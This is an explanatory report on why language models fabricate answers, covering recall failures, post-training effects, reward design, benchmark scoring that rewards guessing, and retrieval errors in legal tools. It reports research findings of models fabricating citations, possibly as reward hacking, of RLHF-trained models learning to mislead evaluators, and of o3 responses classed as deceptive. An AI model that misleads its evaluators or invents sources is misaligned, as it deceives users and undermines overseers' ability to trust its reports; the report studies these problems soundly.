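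Errors may occur in runs because the topic is obscure. Chakrabarti therefore also intervened, using a stronger model's probabilities to adjust the choice of tokens where it and the original model disagreed sharply. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models, which is causal evidence that early token choices affect later claims. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's better knowledge, although the method held the average disagreement between the models fixed to limit this.

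In the paper, larger models were more accurate overall. On one set of questions, 37% of the 0.6B model's claims were supported, compared with 75% of the 32B model's. But the 32B model's error rate rose from about 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end.

### Whether the right answer was in the model

A model sometimes gets a question wrong even though it can give the relevant fact when asked differently. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist in a way that fits two similar candidates, then add a fact that rules one out. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and gives Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the choices. A model that follows the usual association picks Einstein. The researchers used separate questions to check whether the model had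 the deciding facts.

Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Depending on the model and setting, 36% to 80% of the errors occurred even though the model answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a model in which the odds of the wrong answer grow with how often its association appears in training text. Their derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidate answers, which comes close to assuming the result. The AI models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so fame alone does not explain the errors. Hu and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural because they could not inspect the AI models' internal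 activity or training data.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) attributes more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to facts the model had stored but failed to recall. Frontier models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the tested facts when answering directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could write out intermediate steps first.

A model can answer wrongly even when the tokens that could begin a correct answer have more total probability than the token selected. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave 24% probability to "Saint", 12% to "St" and 13% to "C", all of which can begin an accepted name for the cathedral. The wrong token "Mos" had 31% and was selected, because software that picks the most probable token does not add up the probabilities of different spellings.

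Across nine chat models with 0.8B to 72B parameters, 16% to 47% of wrong answers occurred when the model had assigned at least 20% probability to the first token of a correct answer, and this share rose with model size. These figures overstate how often the model had the answer, because in about 80% of such cases it produced a correct first token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had "Smith" available. Only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers began with a wrong first token when a correct one had substantial probability.

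In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found a similar limit in models from 0.6B to 14B parameters. When a model chose the wrong first token, the researchers could often decode the correct one from its middle layers. Strengthening that token at the last layer made most of the models choose it in the majority of failures. Yet most of the full answers were still wrong, so a decodable first token does not mean the model had the complete fact.

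There is also some evidence that models represent when the answer they give is unsupported, which is different from having the right answer stored internally. In a 2B Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a direction that was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This finding is correlational, and the signal did not stop the model from answering. When asked if it was sure it knew an unfamiliar name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes".

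Wrong answers are harder to detect when they rely on a familiar name. In tests by Cheang and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, detectors separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 when the error did not rely on the name, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when it did. If the model answers that Obama was born in Chicago, its internal activity may look much as it does when it recalls a fact correctly.

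## How training after pretraining raises or lowers fabrication

Post-training changes how readily a model answers or declines, so it can make fabrication rarer or more common. The outcome depends on what the example answers contain and which responses the training rewards.

### Example answers about unfamiliar facts

Developers often begin post-training by having the model imitate example answers. If those answers state facts that the model did not learn in pretraining, imitation may teach it to give answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that is now several generations old. Before fine-tuning the model, they collected 170 of its answers to each question and classed the fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then built training sets of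 equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy on other questions peaked once the model had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. It then fell as the model learned the rest. Across all the training sets, a linear formula fitted the results well:

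test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the training examples are known and half are unknown, learning all the known ones adds about 3.7 points, and learning all the unknown ones removes about 4.2.

The model also became less accurate on facts it had known well. A version trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of questions about these well-known facts correctly at its best point in training, but only 55.8% by the time it could reproduce its whole training set. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training set, which suggests that the model had learned a general tendency to answer without a basis.

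Stopping training early avoided most of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of the questions. It therefore got about 36% of all questions right instead of 43%, and about 22% wrong instead of 57%.

The experiment covered one model and short factual questions, but later work is consistent with its result. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that learning a new fact made its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. To reduce this risk, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models kept their example answers in line with what the models had learned in pretraining.

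### Preferences of raters who do not check

In preference training, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Raters can see at a glance that an answer cites a source, but checking whether the source exists takes much longer. An invented citation looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't check, and an answer with either may look better than an answer with no citation.

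*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) simulates a rater who doesn't check whether citations exist, using a simple preference model based only on how many citations an answer has and how plausible they look. Given pairs of answers from a base model (one with pretraining only) and its post-trained version, the preference model preferred the post-trained answer 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure was 52%, so the preference was almost entirely for quantity. This shows what an unchecked reward would favour, not what human raters chose. In a study that Naboulsi cites as well, Wen and colleagues (2024) found more direct evidence that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead evaluators, although nobody had trained them to.

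Preference training can also harm calibration, which worsened in GPT-4 after post-training. This is probably because a rater's choice shows which answer is better but not how probable it should be. Training can therefore push the favoured answer's probability towards 100% even if answers of that kind are right only 70% of the time. Some of the lost information may remain accessible. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that the confidence such models state in words is better calibrated than their probabilities.

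### Rewards for correct answers only

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, learn largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and an algorithm makes rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore gets an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0.

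In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and tested them on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Their safety report, the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), gives hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 was also more accurate than o1, at 59% against 47%. If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 left about 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%, which fits OpenAI's comment that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong. OpenAI attributes o4-mini's result partly to its smaller size, which leaves it with less knowledge. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1 was also trained with it.

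Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, made a cleaner comparison by testing the same models before and after reinforcement finetuning. They used problems with no determinate answer, many of them made by altering competition questions. In one, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, but the altered problem no longer gives the starting number. A model trained in the usual way assumed a list of 18 numbers and answered 37. That fits a list from 27 to 44, but erasing 21 from a list from 18 to 52 gives the same average.

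Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Even so, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of unanswerable problems fell from 30% before training to 8% after. The rate fell for all four models in the study.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding the model for declining them, raised the same model's refusal rate to 85%. On unanswerable factual questions, which the training had not included, the rate reached 99%. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model barely improved until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%, and at 50% some models lost about 10 points of accuracy on solvable problems. On solvable problems, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both still receive zero reward, so the training does not encourage the model to decline a problem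 that is merely too hard for it.

OpenAI later adopted a similar idea. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the model on tasks it couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken, and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. When testers removed the image that a question referred to, OpenAI classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. However, on a benchmark of questions that models should abstain from answering, GPT-5 abstained on only 53%, compared with 44% for o3.

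Errors in ordinary use also fell. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the card, shows that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5's reasoning version. On short factual questions without web access, the change was greatest in GPT-5's smaller model, which had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 75% for o4-mini, and was only two points less accurate. The card does not separate the effect of the new rewards from that of other changes, but it shows that a reasoning model can guess less often than o4-mini did.

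### A pre-registered study of fake citations

In the main experiments, Naboulsi tracked fabrication through the stages of post-training to test whether invented citations are a case of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model.

The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic papers and medicine, with 100 questions per subject in each of these groups, or cells:

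- **Known-real:** the relevant work exists and other works cite it often.
- **Obscure-but-real:** the work exists, but has only 2 to 49 citations.
- **Unanswerable:** no such work exists, so any citation offered for it is false.

Twelve open-weight models answered every question. They were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion, each saved at four points: after pretraining, after training on example answers, after preference training, and in final form. Naboulsi later added three models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Software looked up each citation in databases, and a language model with web search reviewed any the databases could not confirm. A response counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

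On obscure-but-real questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. Across the whole study, the base models gave citations in only 5% to 21% of their responses, compared with 76% to 84% for the final models, so their low fabrication rate does not mean that they cite carefully. Most of the increase came with training on example answers, which raised the odds of fabrication tenfold before preference training, so raters' preferences alone cannot explain the rise. After preference training the odds were 17 times those of the base models, and the final stage did not increase them.

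The strongest result came from changing only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for at least two academic citations, the fabrication rate of post-trained models rose 39.5 points, from 34.2% to 73.7%. In base models it fell 8.3 points, because they mostly stopped citing. The two changes differ by 47.8 points, or by 41.5 points when the three extra models are included. One of those three was a base model that, like the post-trained models, fabricated more when asked for citations.

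Naboulsi included a prompt that asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources, because asking for citations might increase errors just by making answers longer. Post-trained models fabricated 28.4 points more often when asked for citations than with the length prompt. Some of this gap arises because they gave more citations per response when asked for them, and each citation is another chance to fabricate.

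These figures include a correction. The registered plan accepted every citation the databases confirmed, but only 12 of 20 such citations passed a manual check, so Naboulsi had the doubtful ones reviewed again. Without the correction, the 47.8-point figure would be 33.5 and the 28.4-point figure would be 12.6.

Naboulsi's results did not support one registered prediction, that fabrication would rise most steeply on obscure-but-real questions, where a model is unlikely to remember the work but a false citation looks plausible. The rise there was not reliably steeper than on known-real questions. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve models. That chance was 83% with fifteen, where the estimated rise was slightly less steep on obscure-but-real questions than on known-real ones.

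The measurements are also limited because Naboulsi alone labelled the sample of 150 citations used to check the automatic judge. Naboulsi agreed with 78% of the judge's fabrication verdicts, and the judge flagged 78% of the citations Naboulsi labelled as fabricated. The differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

Naboulsi's answer to whether reward hacking explains fabricated citations is "possibly, but not proven". A model trained to follow instructions will supply citations on request whether or not it has real ones, even if no reward favoured fake ones. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changed too.

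### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues did change the reward, though for short answers rather than citations. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and training maximises

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, some algebra gives the average reward:

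average reward = p² − (q − p)²

Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p, so the model earns the most by stating the true probability. The average reward is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.27.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score, another common measure for forecasts, would bring this problem back even with the correctness term. If an answer had a 30% chance of being correct (p = 0.3), a model that reported that confidence honestly would earn about −0.31 on average, less than the zero it would earn for a deliberately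 wrong answer with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with accompanying paragraphs, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points with the ordinary reward and 3 points with the new one. Accuracy was 63.0% with the ordinary reward and 62.1% with the new one. On six other datasets, the new reward reduced the gap from 46 points to 21 and slightly increased accuracy. It also made responses more than twice as long, because the model added an analysis of its own uncertainty.

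A variant for mathematics lost more accuracy. Damani and colleagues first trained it on 500 example analyses of uncertainty, and it became the best calibrated of their mathematics models. But its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% under the ordinary reward. A model trained with this method can also still give a wrong answer, and the low confidence attached to it helps only if the user sees it or software acts on it. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and tries to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

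### Rewarding abstention

Rewarding abstentions more than wrong answers gives the model a direct incentive to abstain. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if p is above 50%.

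The training algorithm compares several responses to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Suppose two responses are wrong and two are abstentions. A reward for correctness alone gives all four the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward scores abstentions higher than wrong answers, so training makes the abstentions more probable.

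Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the average percentages of wrong and correct answers; the models abstained on the rest.

| Model and setting | Before training: wrong / correct | Correct-only reward: wrong / correct | Three-way reward: wrong / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 53.1 / 32.1 | 63.3 / 36.7 | 20.5 / 31.0 |
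| Llama, with documents | 54.1 / 37.7 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 18.8 / 44.4 |
| Qwen, no documents | 61.4 / 22.7 | 70.6 / 28.6 | 12.9 / 18.6 |
| Qwen, with documents | 46.5 / 38.6 | 50.1 / 47.9 | 14.6 / 37.6 |

Compared with the correct-only reward, the three-way reward lowered the share of wrong answers by 29 to 58 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 6 to 10. A doctor, for example, may accept this trade-off, but someone collecting ideas to check later may not.

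Developers can change how readily a model answers instead of abstaining by adjusting the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, raising the score for abstaining from 0 to 0.2 means the model must be more than 60% sure, rather than 50%, before answering has the higher expected score. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

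Fixed rewards can also stop learning altogether. *KARL* (2026) describes "abstention collapse", in which every response in a group is an abstention and earns the same reward, which leaves the algorithm no differences to learn from. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the reward for abstaining during training, using the model's several attempts at each question to judge whether it knew the answer. This preserved the model's baseline accuracy but beat the fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

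## How test scoring rewards guessing

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, and give zero points to both wrong answers and "I don't know". A training reward for correct answers only works the same way, but benchmark scoring has a wider influence because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and finished models.

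### Why guessing wins on accuracy

As with that training reward, guessing a random birthday has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know", even though the guess has only a one in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that abstaining never gives a model the highest expected score on a test that only marks answers right or wrong, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

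They also compared two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In a second run, they prompted the models to guess if unsure, explaining that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
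| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, o4-mini is 4.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. Of the questions it answers, GPT-5-mini gets 43% right, compared with 21% for o4-mini. When the prompt makes clear that both models should guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often.

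The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer another 62% of the questions. The share it answered correctly rose by 5.8 percentage points, and the share it answered wrongly rose by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common this kind of scoring is. Only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. The other nine included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions written by experts. They also included SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real software and a faulty fix scores the same as admitting they have none.

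The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. A reply judged fair despite factual errors can get 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4. So "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly false answer.

The survey covers the tests that leaderboards feature most prominently, but some other tests do give credit for declining to guess. One question on a bias benchmark, for example, describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

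### When a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error costs L points, then for a model with a probability p of being right,

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer only if

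p > L / (1 + L)

Suppose a model is 60% confident and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. Answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. It would need to be more than 75% confident to answer.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Best choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.6 | answer |
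| 1 | above 50% | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | above 75% | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | above 90% | −3.0 | abstain |

(The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2.) A tester can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving partial credit for abstaining. If an abstention earns 0.75 points and an error earns 0, a model again does best to answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

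The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 80% confident but right 60% of the time will answer at a penalty of 3 and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't adjust to a penalty that only the grader knows. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question. For example, the prompt might say that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. A model can then guess on one test and abstain on another, and testers can measure how well it adjusts to the scoring rule.

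In February 2026 they tried this on the SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tested a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it returns the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table gives points per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it.

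| Model | No rubric, scored on accuracy | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Without a rubric, the check reduced wrong answers substantially. The published scores imply a drop from 28% to 9% of questions for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. But all four models became less accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

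The gain of one or two points at a penalty of 0 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a different technique. Abstaining is pointless there, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that asked the model to pick the better of its two answers. Claude Opus 4.5's result in that column is more telling. It gained 9 points without any check, just from being told to guess, so a conventional accuracy score partly measures how willing a model is to guess.

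With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than three quarters of the answers given were right. The models were told the penalty, so the negative scores came from overconfidence rather than a hidden scoring rule.

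### Current guessing rates

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent writes the questions from reliable sources, and people review them (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The first version had 6,000 questions. Version 1.1, from October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, so most models now score lower. Models do about equally well on the public and private questions, so leaked questions probably do not explain the scores.

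Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives three main results for each model. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. The third is the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

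The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, not the share of its answers that are false. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers are false. One that gets 20 right, 20 wrong and skips 60 has a rate of 25%, although half its answers are false.

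At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it did not get right. Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, although its published figures imply an accuracy of about 59%.

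| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

The same pattern appeared at the benchmark's launch in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Grok 4 was the most accurate model but Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead on accuracy with 53%, but its hallucination rate was 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It answered about 41% of all questions wrongly.

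Press reports often confuse these measures. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These add up to 142%, and under that definition the total could not exceed 100%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) treats the net score as a measure of hallucination and calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's hallucination rate was lower.

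A model can guess less without giving fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was 4 points more accurate. The comparison doesn't show what caused the drop, because the models differ in other ways too.

### Getting easy questions right every time

How a benchmark scores repeated attempts also affects how much guessing helps. A model that picks at random among four options is right on 25% of single attempts. Over four attempts, it succeeds 68% of the time if the benchmark requires at least one right answer, and 0.4% of the time if all four must be right.

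*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published on 24 November, applies the strict standard to easy tasks. Its 544 prompts form families of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. To pass a family, a model has to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and across the variants.

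Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but on average they passed only 85.8% of the families. Under a more lenient standard, which required one success in four attempts, all five passed every family, so they could do the tasks but not consistently. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, and *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon next. The weakest model scored 80 points lower under the strict standard than under the lenient one.

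These figures do not show how reliable models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions where a failure would look absurd. Each family was also built from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so most errors were misread images rather than invented facts. The strict standard makes lucky guesses nearly worthless, but gives a model no reason to abstain unless abstentions earn credit.

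### Objections to the scoring argument

In OpenAI's plain-language account of the research, Kalai and colleagues say that developers who select models for accuracy will tend to keep those that guess, although evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The survey of benchmarks shows that this incentive exists but doesn't measure how strong its effect is.

Anthropic faced the same leaderboards as its competitors, yet its Claude models had low hallucination rates in 2025. This suggests that the incentive to guess on tests does not alone determine how often a model hallucinates. There is stronger causal evidence for the effect of rewards during training, since wrong answers fell sharply when Wei and colleagues changed the reward.

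Another objection is that any penalty is arbitrary. A wrong expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, while a wrong load limit for a lift could kill someone, so no single penalty suits both. The choice of penalty can also change which model ranks first. On the AA-Omniscience figures above, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon only if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point. Ranking by accuracy doesn't avoid this choice, because it sets the penalty at zero. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing models at several penalties, which would let a hospital and a quiz writer each use the results for the penalty that fits their needs.

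Penalties for wrong answers can also encourage too much abstention. If they are high enough, a program that never answers can outscore a useful model. Testers therefore need to report accuracy alongside any measure of error. Sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining also leaves no room for hedged answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. An answer such as "I would guess 1843" may be more useful than either a flat claim or a refusal.

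The most serious doubt about open rubrics is whether a model that behaves well under a stated penalty will also do so in ordinary use. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be, so a model could learn to be careful only when the prompt contains a scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. Such tests could apply an unstated penalty suited to each question, to measure whether a model can judge how much an error matters. However, assessing different kinds of harm is difficult. Their experiment changed only the prompts, so it did not test how a model trained on open rubrics would behave without one.

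### Who has changed their scoring

Artificial Analysis includes a measure of guessing in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Sebastian Raschka explains that AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of version 5.0 of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate).

These weights discourage many guesses. Suppose a model gets 59% of the questions right, gets 5% wrong, and abstains on the other 36%. It earns 5.9 points for accuracy and 4.4 for avoiding hallucination, for a total of 10.3 out of 15. If it guessed on the remaining questions and got 30% of them right, its accuracy would rise to about 70%, but its hallucination rate would be 100% and its total would fall to 7.0.

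Artificial Analysis has also changed how it tests legal work. With Harvey, which created the underlying benchmark, it now checks each document a model produces against the source files. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a net score that subtracts a point for each error. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives both accuracy and error rates on SimpleQA. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a few extra tests will have little effect while the most widely used benchmarks still reward guessing.

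Humanity's Last Exam partly fits this pattern. Scale AI, which runs its leaderboard, ranks models by accuracy but also asks them to state their confidence and reports their calibration error. Calibration error reveals overconfidence, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gave only wrong answers, all with zero confidence, would have a perfect calibration score, as it would under the Brier penalty alone.

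## Why models fabricate even when given sources, files and tools

Many AI systems can search the web, open files or run programs before they answer, so they don't have to rely on what the model memorised in training. This reduces fabrication but does not end it. A search can return the wrong document, the model can misread a relevant one, and sometimes the model writes about a document it never received.

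### How each step of a search can add an error

Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation. Software turns the user's question into a search query, retrieves documents that resemble it and selects passages to add to the model's prompt. The model then generates an answer from that prompt. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an exchange that went wrong at every stage. A user asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional.

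1. Query: the question assumed that the judge existed, and the search went ahead on that assumption.
2. Retrieval: the search found a court order from 2010, probably because the order uses the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name is William Luther.
3. Selection: the order was unpublished and almost no later case had cited it, so it was a poor answer to a request for notable opinions. The tool kept it.
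4. Reading: a Judge Brinkema wrote the order, which concerned an earlier decision by a Judge Ellis. The answer implied that Ellis was the author.
5. Writing: the answer still presented the order as a notable opinion by Wilgarten, which its own next sentence contradicted.

The order and its citation were real, so a lawyer who only checked that the case existed would have found nothing wrong.

Choosing the right source is especially hard in law because a ruling can match the wording of a question but no longer apply. When asked about the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, Lexis+ AI described it as current law, although in 2022 the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey*, the case that established the test. The tool cited a different case, which is still valid but describes *Casey*.

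A model can misread a source and attribute a statement to the wrong party. Westlaw's research tool reported that a court had recognised players' ownership of digital goods in the game Second Life, but the passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game. When writing its answer, a model can also add something found in none of the documents. Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

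### Commercial legal research tools

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, the parent company of Westlaw, made similar promises. Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered before the study began in spring 2024. These included bar exam questions, points on which regional courts disagree, and questions with a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

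| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a search tool. LexisNexis's promise was true only in the sense that its links led to real documents.

Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, which explains why it left so many questions unanswered. Nearly half of the full answers it did give were hallucinated. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so it had more chances to include a false statement. The grading also involved some judgement. A separate grader who hadn't seen the original verdicts agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48.

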